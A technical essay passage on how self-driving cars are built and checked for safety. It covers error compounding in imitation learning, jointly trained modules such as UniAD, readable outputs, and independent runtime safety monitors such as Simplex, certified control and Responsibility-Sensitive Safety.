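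J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound grows with T² because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and can spoil every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 10. If the car recovered at once from each mistake, the extra cost would be about 0.1. The bound is tight, meaning that the cost does grow this fast for some tasks.

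Tesla's system issues 36 commands a second, so a one-minute drive has 2,160 steps. To keep T²ε below 1, the network would have to disagree with the expert less than about once in 4.7 million commands. A real car recovers from most small errors, so this figure reflects the weakness of the worst-case guarantee more than the way cars behave.

The bound also has a flaw when the action is a steering angle. It counts any difference from the expert as a mistake, and a network almost never matches an angle exactly, so ε is close to 1 however good the network is. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured errors by their size instead, and the result was worse. They constructed tasks in which the expert is smooth and the machine settles down by itself after any disturbance. Even there, any smooth controller that learns only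 from recordings, and that reacts only to the present state, can suffer a driving error of at least

C · min(1.05ᵀ · ε, c)

Here ε is the typical error size on the expert's own states, C is a constant, and c is a ceiling that depends on how smooth the controller is. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. For machines that do not settle on their own, the factor can be 2ᵀ, and then no method of learning from such recordings avoids it.

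In a simplified case, a machine's offset x grows by 20% at each step and either stays on the same side of zero or switches sides, but the learner doesn't know which. The expert never leaves x = 0, so the recordings can't show it. If the learner adds a correction of k times the offset, the offset is multiplied at each step by 1.2 + k or −1.2 + k. Choosing k = −1.2 brings the first machine to zero in one step but multiplies the second machine's offset by −2.4 at each step. No choice of k gets both factors below 1.2 in size. In the actual proof, each machine would settle if left alone, and only the attempt to copy the expert makes it unstable.

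Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of these machines. As training went on, the imitator's error on held-out recordings fell, but its error when controlling the machine rose. Over long runs, random commands did better than any of the learned controllers.

These are constructed worst cases, and nobody has shown that a road car is one. The result also assumes that the learner doesn't know the machine's dynamics. If the dynamics are known, designers can restrict the search to controllers that stabilise the machine, though the search may be slow. Engineers know a car's dynamics rather well, so the theorem is a reason to use that knowledge, which a learner that only imitates ignores.

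### Teaching the network to recover

One remedy is to show the network what to do after a mistake. Ross and colleagues call their method DAgger, for dataset aggregation. The expert drives first and the network trains on the recordings. Then the network drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the correct action. The engineers add these labels to the old data, train again and repeat, then keep the version that does best on validation. The bound becomes

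J(network) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε + a constant

where ε is now the error over the situations that the successive networks got into, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake sends the car off a bridge, u can be as large as T and the square returns.

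DAgger also requires a partly trained network to drive, which is safe in the video games the researchers used but dangerous on a motorway. A fleet of cars supervised by human drivers offers a substitute. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a survey of the industry's shift to end-to-end driving, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) report that Tesla uses drivers' interventions as a training signal. But an intervention shows the right action only from the moment the driver takes over.

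Deliberately perturbing the training images avoids having to let a novice network drive. Bojarski and colleagues mounted cameras to the left and right of the central one to capture the view from an off-centre car. They warped images to create further shifts and rotations, and labelled each with the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts other cars and trees, but they judged this harmless for training.

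Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that a related method works in general, provided the expert can recover from limited disturbances. The method adds random noise to the expert's commands during driving, so the recordings include the expert's recoveries. This prevents the exponential growth without repeated rounds of correction. It avoids the 2ᵀ result by changing the recordings, and Simchowitz and colleagues agree that well-spread data are enough for plain imitation.

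*Action chunking* needs no new data. The network predicts a sequence of commands, and the machine carries them all out before the network processes a new image. This interrupts the loop through which errors feed back. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method works with long enough chunks if the machine is stable on its own. A robot arm is stable in this way when a fast low-level controller tracks the requested positions, and a car that follows a planned path with a conventional controller may have the same structure. The drawback is a delay in responding to new images. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 10 metres during a half-second chunk.

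### Practising in simulation

*Reinforcement learning* drops the expert's actions and scores the outcome. The network drives in a simulator, each step t earns a reward rₜ, and training adjusts the weights to increase

J(θ) = expected value of Σ rₜ

Here J is a total to be raised, whereas before it was a cost. Training makes commands more likely if they led to a high total and less likely if they led to a low one. The designers might give one point for each metre of progress and subtract 10,000 for a collision. Missing the pedestrian then loses 10,000 points, however rare such moments are, while missing the parked car loses none. The network also trains on the situations that its own commands produce, including its own drifts, so this kind of *closed-loop training* directly addresses compounding error. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual approach as imitation first, for ordinary competence,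 then reinforcement learning for rare and dangerous cases.

The simulator has to show what the cameras would see after each command. Tesla trained a second network for this, which generates the next frames for all eight cameras from the current video and the steering and pedal commands. The driving network then responds to those frames with new commands. Elluswamy presented the simulator mainly as a way of testing new versions, but when asked, he confirmed that Tesla also applies rewards or penalties there, for instance for collisions. One of his clips recreates an incident in which a Tesla drove too close to a pedestrian with a dog. The clip shows the pedestrian and the dog but is missing a stop sign, an omission he called unimportant. He is probably right for that test, but such errors matter more when a network is trained in the simulator. Nebot and Berrio Perez list simulation fidelity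 and the choice of reward among the method's limits.

### What the companies are building

Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's driving software, from 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network from camera to controls. Version 14 is about 30 times larger and also uses sound to detect sirens. In a December 2025 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, which has the same title as Elluswamy's, Kurek used "pixels-to-actuation" to describe the company's legged robots as well as its cars. Elluswamy also argues that a single network makes it easier to keep the delay constant, whatever is happening on the road.

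Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, plans a "large driving model" that also learns to turn sensor data into a path, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its cars will carry 11 cameras, five radars and a laser scanner, so Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone is separate from its decision to learn end to end.

Nebot and Berrio Perez conclude that end-to-end learning is becoming the dominant commercial strategy. Much of their evidence comes from the companies, and popularity with manufacturers doesn't prove that the approach is safe. They also report that Tesla's system moves into the correct lane too late for some turns and sometimes obeys a lower speed limit outside the hours when it applies, although an engineer could write the speed-limit rule in a line of code.

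The newest designs are *vision-language-action models*, which add a language model to the chain. One part turns the images into internal signals. The language model combines these with the car's recent motion and, in "reasoning" versions, with a description of the scene that it writes itself. A last part produces a path, or a set of possible paths with probabilities. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, an openly available reasoning model for driving, has about 10 billion parameters, some 40,000 times as many as the 2016 network. Elluswamy showed similar reasoning at Tesla, where the network inferred from a detour sign that the car must turn left. Generating so much text takes too long in a moving car, so he suggests writing out the reasoning in training and leaving it implicit on the road.

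### Finding out why it failed

When a car with a modular design hits a pedestrian, engineers can check each module's output. If the pedestrian is missing from the object list, they repair the detector. Bojarski and colleagues admitted that their network cannot be cleanly divided into perception and steering parts, so engineers may be unable to identify the source of a bad command.

Developers usually address the difficulty of inspecting end-to-end networks by adding outputs that people can read. Tesla's network can produce a three-dimensional model of the car's surroundings, the positions and likely movements of other vehicles, and explanations in words. Engineers can then check whether the network detected a pedestrian.

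But a readable output shows only that the information was somewhere in the network, and the command may not have depended on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) calls this failure a "perception-action binding gap". Evidence of the hazard is available and the model could produce a safe path, but the evidence has too little influence on the path it does produce. The paper proposes comparing the model's paths for two scenes that differ in the hazard but not in the car's past motion. If adding an obstacle hardly changes the path, the obstacle has little influence on it, even if the model describes the obstacle correctly. Detaching the readable outputs at run time, as Elluswamy suggests, does not close this gap. Designers can narrow it by making the planner work from the readable outputs, but that puts an interface back into the network.

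## The case for training modules together

Engineers who train modules jointly hope to let the driving result shape perception and still have readable outputs to inspect after a crash. This assumes that those outputs are still correct after joint training and that the plan depends on them.

### Three systems with one name

In their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that "end-to-end" has become overloaded. Engineers use it for at least three kinds of system, which differ in what the driving loss can change.

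| System | Readable outputs between camera and plan | What the driving loss trains |
|---|---|---|
| One opaque network | None required | The whole network |
| Jointly trained modules | Objects, lanes, forecasts | Perception and planning, alongside a separate loss for each readable output |
| Learned planner on separate perception | Whatever the perception module supplies | The planner only |

NVIDIA's 2016 steering network is opaque in this sense. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a learned planner that uses scene features from a separately pretrained perception network. If those features contain little information about cyclists, training the planner won't fix that. But retraining the planner leaves the perception network unchanged, so earlier tests of that network remain valid.

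Guan and colleagues also distinguish outputs that exist only during training from those that remain available while the car is driving. Both can improve what the network learns, but a monitor can read only the second kind.

### How UniAD works

The best-known example of joint training is UniAD, a system for cars with six cameras that Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). Researchers still compare later designs with it, although some have surpassed it.

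UniAD first turns the camera images into features and projects them onto a grid seen from above. The grid has 200 × 200 cells, each about half a metre wide and holding 256 numbers. A tracking module then searches the grid using *queries*, which are lists of 256 numbers that each stand for one possible object. A query that finds a car follows it from frame to frame. One extra query represents the self-driving vehicle. A mapping module uses its own queries to find lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area.

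The motion module combines the object and map queries, and forecasts six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds. The occupancy module predicts which grid cells each of them will fill, now and over the next two seconds. Finally, the planner takes the vehicle's own query, adds a command (left, right or straight on), consults the grid again and produces a path τ̂ for the next three seconds. A last step adjusts this path to minimise

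f(τ) = |τ − τ̂|² + 5 · Σ D(τₜ, Oₜ)

The first term keeps the adjusted path τ close to the planned one. D grows as the path nears cells that the occupancy map O marks as occupied at time t.

People can read the boxes, lanes, forecasts and occupancy maps, but the modules mostly pass each other queries. Putting a box on a list is a yes-or-no decision, so a tiny change in the tracker's weights usually leaves the list unchanged, and the gradient is zero. The numbers in a query change smoothly with the weights, so gradients can pass through them during training.

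The total loss is the sum of five parts:

L = L(track) + L(map) + L(motion) + L(occupancy) + L(plan)

The planning loss, L(plan), penalises distance from the human driver's path and overlap with other road users. It also penalises near misses, at lower weights, by checking for overlap with the car's outline enlarged by half a metre and by a metre. If the planned path clips a cyclist, the loss rises, and training adjusts the planner, the motion layers that shaped the vehicle's query, and the tracking and mapping layers that fed the motion module.

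According to the supplement to the UniAD paper, Hu and colleagues froze the image-reading layers throughout to save memory, and froze the layers that build the grid before training on the planning loss began. The planning loss could therefore change how UniAD searches the grid, but not how it builds the grid from camera images. The planning loss also didn't train the occupancy module directly, because the occupancy map affects the plan only through a final adjustment to the plan, which does not run during training. UniAD is thus partly a set of jointly trained modules and partly a learned planner that runs on separately trained perception.

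### What the ablations showed

In an *ablation*, researchers remove parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Hu and colleagues trained several versions of UniAD and scored each version's plans against recorded drives.

| Version | Average distance from the human's path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only, no intermediate tasks | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| All tasks, each with a separate output branch | 1.15 m | 0.94% |
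| Tracking, mapping and motion connected to planning | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| The same, plus occupancy | 1.00 m | 0.43% |

A network trained on extra tasks in separate branches planned slightly worse than one trained only to plan. Connecting the tasks improved planning, and most of the drop in collisions came when the occupancy module was added.

That module influences the path mainly through the last adjustment, a hand-written formula applied to a readable map. In a separate comparison, turning the adjustment on cut the average collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53%, but moved the path slightly further from the human's. This is good evidence for keeping a readable map, but weaker evidence for joint training. None of the four versions tests joint training directly, which would require keeping all the connections while stopping the planning loss from reaching the earlier modules.

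Later comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of joint training. In *UniTeD* (2026), a system that learned perception and planning together scored 2.8 points higher on a standard planning measure than one with the two set up separately. *HiP-AD* (2025) reports a clear gain from running perception and planning side by side, so that each can use the other's latest results, instead of running perception first. The *HiP-AD* result supports two-way communication between perception and planning, which is different from training them jointly.

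Some evidence also suggests that planners can work well without the labelled tasks. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents UAD, a planner that needs no human-drawn 3D boxes. Its collision rate three seconds ahead was 0.43%, against 0.71% for UniAD, and it ran 3.4 times as fast. UniAD was slow, running at 1.8 frames a second on a data-centre chip. If a planner can do without labelled objects and lanes, the main reason to keep them is that people can inspect them.

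### What came after

Many newer designs drop UniAD's fixed order of tasks. In DriveTransformer (2025), as Guan and colleagues describe it, the tasks exchange information with each other, with the sensor data and with earlier frames through the same few operations. *Perception in Plan* (2025) reverses the usual direction by using candidate paths to choose which regions the system looks at, and the system looks again at each step of the plan. WoTE (2025) predicts how the scene would develop under each candidate path and uses the predictions to score the paths.

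LEAD (2026) instead changes the expert driver that the network learns from, narrowing the gap between the information available to the expert and what the network's cameras show. In a simulator, the expert may have information about a pedestrian hidden behind a van and brake early. The network's cameras don't show the pedestrian, so nothing in its input explains the braking.

Driving performance also depends on how scene information reaches the planner. UniAD's planner compresses it into a single query. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) replaced that planner with one that has a separate query for each criterion it scores. With the same training objective, the closed-loop driving score rose from 40.5 to 59.4. But giving the planner more information does not always help. In the experiments in *What Matters for Scalable and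 Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), the car drove more robustly when the scene features were compressed before they reached the planner.

### What the companies combine

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, comes closest to the middle position. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its model exchange learned signals, and training can adjust all of them based on the final result. The model also explicitly outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout. Waymo uses these outputs to check plans on the road, run simulations and score driving.

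Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models, but rejects a single network that maps pixels to steering because its decisions are hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Neither the blog post nor the interview gives test results to support this. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start.

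Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, keeps firmer boundaries between modules. Its *Compound AI* (2025) combines end-to-end learning with purpose-built parts, and uses separate models for sensing, planning and acting. This lets Mobileye measure the time between failures separately for perception and for driving decisions. For redundancy within perception, one system predicts where the lane is, another judges whether that prediction is valid, and a fallback system takes over if it is not. Mobileye states that if each system fails with probability at most ε, independently of the others, the combined error is of order ε².

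The combined system errs only when two of its parts fail together. Either the judge accepts a wrong prediction, the fallback fails after the judge rejects a wrong prediction, or the fallback fails after a false alarm. If each part fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, each of these cases has a probability of at most ε², so if ε is 1%, the combined error is at most 0.03%. Independence is doubtful, however, because a low sun can blind every system that relies on the same camera.

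NVIDIA runs two complete systems in parallel, a safety-certified classical stack for perception and planning and an end-to-end stack that runs its Alpamayo model. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the end-to-end stack does the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and the classical stack provides backup and guardrails.

GM's *Compound AI* describes the industry as converging on designs that combine end-to-end learning with structure. That may be broadly right, but these designs rest on different safety arguments. Some train modules jointly and keep their outputs readable, some use separate models with measured failure rates, and some run two systems side by side. Evidence for one of these arguments doesn't support the others.

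### Passing on a probability instead of a label

A readable interface can also include uncertainty. Matni and colleagues proposed "uncertainty as interface" for their co-designed modules. The perception module might output a position with a spread, several possible paths with a probability for each, or a grid with the probability that each cell is occupied.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dark shape in the lane is a solid object. Hitting it would cost 1,000 units of harm, and braking costs 20 in delay, discomfort and risk from behind. Braking in time avoids the collision. The planner compares

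carry on: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100

brake: 20

and brakes. It would do so for any probability above 2%. Now suppose that perception reports an object only when it is more than 50% sure. The planner receives "no obstacle", puts the cost of carrying on at zero, and drives into the shape one time in ten.

An engineer could lower the reporting threshold to 2%, which would work in this case. But on a wet road with a lorry close behind, braking might carry a loss of 150 and be worthwhile only above 15%. The right threshold depends on the losses from the available actions, which are represented in the planner but not in the detector. If the detector reports a probability instead of a label, the planner can apply the right threshold in both situations.

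The probability has to be accurate, though. If perception gives shapes a 10% chance of being solid but only 1% of them are, the true expected loss from carrying on is only 10, and the car brakes unnecessarily for shadows.

UniAD discards much of this information. At inference, it drops new detections that score below 0.4. Its motion module computes a spread around each point of a forecast path, but only the points go into the final forecast. The last adjustment to the planned path treats each cell as either occupied or free. Weighting each cell in D by its probability of being occupied would be a small change to the formula, and would let even cells with a low probability shift the path slightly.

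Plans can be uncertain as well. If half of all drivers pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise its average distance from their paths will output a path into the van. VADv2 (2024) avoids this by learning a distribution over possible actions. The system still has to choose one action, and Guan and colleagues point out that such a distribution is useful only if it ranks safe actions above unsafe ones.

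### Do the readable outputs still mean what they say?

Joint training can change the meaning of an output. Suppose a car is 10 metres ahead, and the planner brakes a little late, so that it would drive best if perception reported 8 metres. If s is the reported distance and λ is the weight on the distance label, training minimises

(s − 8)² + λ(s − 10)²

The result is s = (8 + 10λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the network outputs 9 metres, and with λ = 9 it outputs 9.8. The output is still called "distance", but it now includes part of a safety margin, so a monitor that treats it as the actual distance will be wrong. With λ = 0, nothing ties the output to distance.

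UniAD still trained its perception modules on labels, and their outputs stayed about as accurate. The tracking score was 0.348 when Hu and colleagues trained tracking alone and 0.358 in the full system, while the lane score fell from 0.305 to 0.302. However, these scores are averages, and the frozen layers limited how far the planning loss could move perception away from its labels.

It is harder to show that the plan depends on the readable outputs. UniAD's planner can bypass the object list because it also takes the grid as input. Hu and colleagues show a scene in which the tracker missed two cars, one of them approaching fast, yet the planner's attention map gave high weight to both. They reasonably count this as robustness, since a planner that used only the list could not have reacted. But an investigator who reads the list would find no reason for the self-driving car to slow down.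 An attention map also shows only where the planner drew information from, and that information may not have changed the path. A better test, which Hu and colleagues do not report, would erase one car from the tracker's output, leave everything else unchanged and measure how far the path moves.

A low collision rate on recorded drives doesn't show that a planner uses its cameras. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) describes a small network that received only the car's own motion, without camera images, and matched the leading planners on distance from the human's path and on collisions. On most recorded roads, a car's current motion is a good predictor of its path over the next three seconds. The other planners may still have used their cameras. In more elaborate planners, final scores also don't show why a change helped. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (2026) points out that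 a gain after adding a prediction task may come from better features, a different ranking of the candidate paths, better candidates, or a flaw in the evaluation.

Designers can force the planner's choice to depend on what perception predicts. Planners such as MP3 and ST-P3 give each candidate path a penalty, based partly on a predicted map of occupied space, and choose the path with the lowest penalty. Adding an obstacle to the map therefore raises the penalty for driving through that space. Hu and colleagues object that these planners rely heavily on hand-tuned penalties, which end-to-end training was meant to avoid.

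Another reply is that a readable output can be useful even if the planner ignores it. Waymo checks proposed paths against explicit objects and road layout, and for that purpose the objects only have to be correct. An investigator who wants to know why the car braked also needs evidence that the objects influenced the path. But if the object list and the plan come from the same learned features, a pedestrian those features miss will be absent from both, and the path will pass the check unless the check uses another source of information.

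## The case for an independent safety check

Some engineers place a small program between the learned system and the actuators instead of trying to prove the learned system safe, whether it is modular, end-to-end or jointly trained. The program lets a command through if it passes a safety test and otherwise substitutes a safe one, usually braking. Only that program and whatever it relies on need a proof. Proofs take a lot of work even for ordinary software. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, cite the operating-system kernel seL4, whose 10,000 or so lines of code took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

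### Two controllers and a switch

The usual arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while the machines were running. An advanced controller, which nobody has proved safe, normally runs the machine. A simple controller stands by, and a monitor switches between the two. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

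The monitor's switching rule uses two sets of states. The *safe region* contains the acceptable states, such as those in which the car has not hit anything. The *recovery region* is the smaller set of safe states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The monitor must switch to the simple controller before the machine leaves the recovery region.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller only brakes, at 4 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car covers another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller at 52 metres. Until then, the advanced controller may plan a lane change or slow down gently.

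If engineers can guarantee braking of only 3 m/s², the switch moves out to about 69 metres, and the advanced controller loses control sooner. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to recover some of that distance. Their monitor for mobile robots calculates the recovery region for current conditions and can switch among several simple controllers. In their tests, it kept the robot safe despite injected faults and shielded a controller trained by behaviour cloning.

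The simple controller doesn't have to be good at driving. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, and applies it to controllers built on large pretrained models. The learned controller proposes actions, and the monitor allows or blocks them.

### What the check has to perceive

In the lorry example, the monitor needs the distance to the lorry. A standard Simplex design gets that distance from the same perception system as the advanced controller, so if the network misses the lorry, neither controller will avoid it. Perception therefore belongs to the *trusted base*, the set of parts that must work for the guarantee to hold.

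Jackson and colleagues concluded that giving the monitor a simpler perception system of its own would not work for cars, because a monitor needs three properties that conflict. It must be *verifiable*, meaning small and simple enough for a proof or exhaustive testing. It must be *tolerant*, so that it steps in only when the proposed action is dangerous. And it must be *sensitive*, so that it prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

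One example is a monitor that uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, in falling snow. If it brakes whenever at least 10% of the laser points come from something close, it will brake for snowflakes and may still miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10% of the beams. Raising the threshold to 90% would make it miss larger obstacles too. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles would solve both problems, but it would probably be too complex to verify.

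Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, are more hopeful about a monitor with its own perception, provided its task is narrow enough. They looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In each, the automated system failed to detect something in its path or disregarded it. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know that an obstacle exists and where it is, but not whether it is a lorry or a crash barrier. They therefore chose a conventional lidar algorithm that groups points by geometry, and worked out when it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

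y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre tall at up to 40 metres. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 40 metres from about 18 metres per second, or from a lower speed once reaction time is included. Above that speed, the proof no longer guarantees that the algorithm will detect the obstacle in time for the car to stop.

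### Evidence that the controller must supply

Jackson and colleagues propose leaving perception to the main system and making it justify its conclusion to the monitor. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, as with a jigsaw puzzle. In their design, *certified control*, the main system sends the monitor a *certificate* containing the proposed action, sensor data that support it and, if needed, an interpretation of the data. The sensor digitally signs its data, so the main system can choose which readings to send but can't alter or invent them.

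To continue straight ahead, the main system must send the monitor lidar points that show an empty lane. The monitor checks that every point is at least a stopping distance away, that the points reach across the lane and from bottom to top, and that neighbouring points are close enough together. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything, so an obstacle larger than the gaps between points would have blocked at least one beam.

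The main system can leave snowflakes out of its certificate because the remaining points still cover the lane. If it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves that out, the points no longer cover the whole lane, so the monitor rejects the certificate and the car stops. An ordinary detector that misses a branch raises no alarm.

The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti. When the researchers altered the software that produced the certificates so that it discarded the cables, the monitor did not let the car proceed. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the certificate software, though all but 98 of those 2,162 lines came from two general-purpose libraries. The car didn't yet sign its lidar data, but in a separate timing test, signing and checking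 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds.

They proved by hand that the monitor's code matches its specification. To link the specification to real obstacles, they used an automated theorem prover to check a statement about points along a line. The step from a line to a two-dimensional lane contains an error. Each point may lie slightly above or below the nominal height of its row, and the stated obstacle size allows for only one such deviation, but points in neighbouring rows can deviate in opposite directions. If rows are 10 centimetres apart and points may deviate by 2 centimetres, the vertical gap can reach 14 centimetres, not 12. The error is easy to fix, and easy to find in a 32-line program.

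The guarantee covers only obstacles above a certain size. *Certified Control*, an earlier account of the same project by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives figures for one setting. At that setting, the check can rule out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles per hour. At the longer distance, it can therefore rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A stricter setting requires more points and takes longer to check.

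Camera-based perception is harder to check. For lane lines, the certificate contains the image and the proposed lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then looks for matching bright edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system, it caught several wrong detections, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or other cars hid them. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which is too long for a production car.

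A band of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, and the researchers describe a Tesla that nearly hit a barrier, presumably for that reason. Their geometric test rejected the lines in that image, but they accept that a more convincing band might pass, so they added a rule that lidar points on the lines must lie on the ground. In a test with one strip of tape raised on a platform, the monitor rejected the false lane. However, the main system calculated the ground's position without supplying evidence for it, so that calculation became part of the trusted base.

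### A rule for keeping a distance

A certificate can show that the lane is clear for a certain distance, but someone must decide what distance is enough. On a busy motorway, no car can rule out every collision, because another driver could always swerve into it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore proposes that a self-driving car should never cause an accident. The paper's model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), developed at Mobileye, expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

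For one car following another, RSS considers the worst reasonable case. The front car brakes as hard as b_max. The rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_min or harder. With v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Take two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s²:

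d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres

While the gap is larger than d, the rear car's driving is unrestricted. Once the gap falls to d, the car must start braking within its response time, and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. The proof is short, because a collision can't happen until the gap has become unsafe, and at that moment there is still just enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof for this direction of travel and a method for transferring the proof to working Python code.

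The formula takes distance as an input, so a perception error enters the calculation directly. The table shows the effect of a 5-metre error on the car in the example.

| Perceived distance | True gap when the rule takes effect | Result if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43.2 m | The rear car stops just in time |
| 5 m too long | 38.2 m | The rear car hits the front car at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) |
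| 5 m too short | 48.2 m | The rear car stops with 5 m to spare, but has to start braking sooner |

Speed errors also affect the check. If the front car is doing 18 m/s and the perception system reports 20 m/s, the check calculates a required gap that is 4.8 metres too small. If perception errors have reliable bounds, a check can allow for them, as the tightened control barrier functions do. For a 5-metre distance error, that means keeping a gap of 48.2 metres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites a variant called PURSS that aims to account for uncertain perception. Without reliable error bounds, the proof applies to the rule but doesn't establish that the car is safe. Jackson and colleagues class RSS as tolerant and sensitive, but unlikely to be verifiable because it relies on complex perception.

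### Needless braking

Even a low false-alarm rate matters because the check runs so often. At ten times a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly triggers a stop once in a million decisions, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving, which is dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

Choosing the parameters of RSS involves the same trade-off. If the front car is assumed to brake at up to 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap grows from 43.2 to 48.2 metres. If it is assumed to be able to stop instantly, the gap is 68.2 metres, which would be hard to keep in normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, since they define what one driver may reasonably assume about another.

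In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured both the crashes a safety check prevents and the unnecessary stops it causes. They added the lidar check from *Perception Simplex* to TransFuser++, a learned end-to-end planner, in the CARLA simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the planner alone crashed in all ten runs, and the check prevented every crash. With an obstacle just outside the lane, the planner alone finished all ten runs safely. With the check, it finished only one, because the check stopped the car in the other nine. This supports the view of Jackson and colleagues that a verifiable check with its own perception has trouble being both sensitive and tolerant.

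The researchers then let the check use the planner's own lane detection. For obstacles in the next lane, the car released the throttle instead of making an emergency stop, and it finished seven of ten runs. They also tested a different remedy in another simulator, with a planner that accepts constraints. When the planner proposes an unsafe action, the check reports the obstacle and the planner proposes another. Every new proposal has to pass the same test, so retrying doesn't weaken the guarantee. The car reached its destination in 29 of 39 runs.

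### Hazards that the rule leaves out

A check protects only against the hazards its rule covers. The lidar certificate treats a paper bag and a rock of the same size alike. The guarantee in *Synergistic Simplex* assumes that obstacles stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover a cyclist crossing the road. RSS allows a car to drive as if a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car won't suddenly step out, because otherwise it would have to crawl past every parked car. If a child does run out, the car may hit the child without breaking the rule.

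Stopping, the usual fallback, can also be wrong. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most run-time checks cover collisions, road boundaries and single manoeuvres. They don't test whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints with its remaining budget, or avoid restricted areas later.

Defenders of the approach, including Jackson and colleagues, reply that such gaps limit what the monitor guarantees but don't make the guarantee less credible. The learned planner can still slow down near a school or respond to a waving police officer, unless the check overrides it. But passing the check doesn't show how well the planner handles those situations, so they need separate evidence.

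### When the check and the planner fail together

The strongest objection is that whatever makes the planner fail may also make the check fail. Two copies of the same program share its bugs, so Simplex relies on parts that do the job differently. Even then, the failures may not be independent, as with Mobileye's redundant lane systems. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and a tenth of those misses happen in fog that makes both fail, they fail together about once in 10,000 obstacles, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent.

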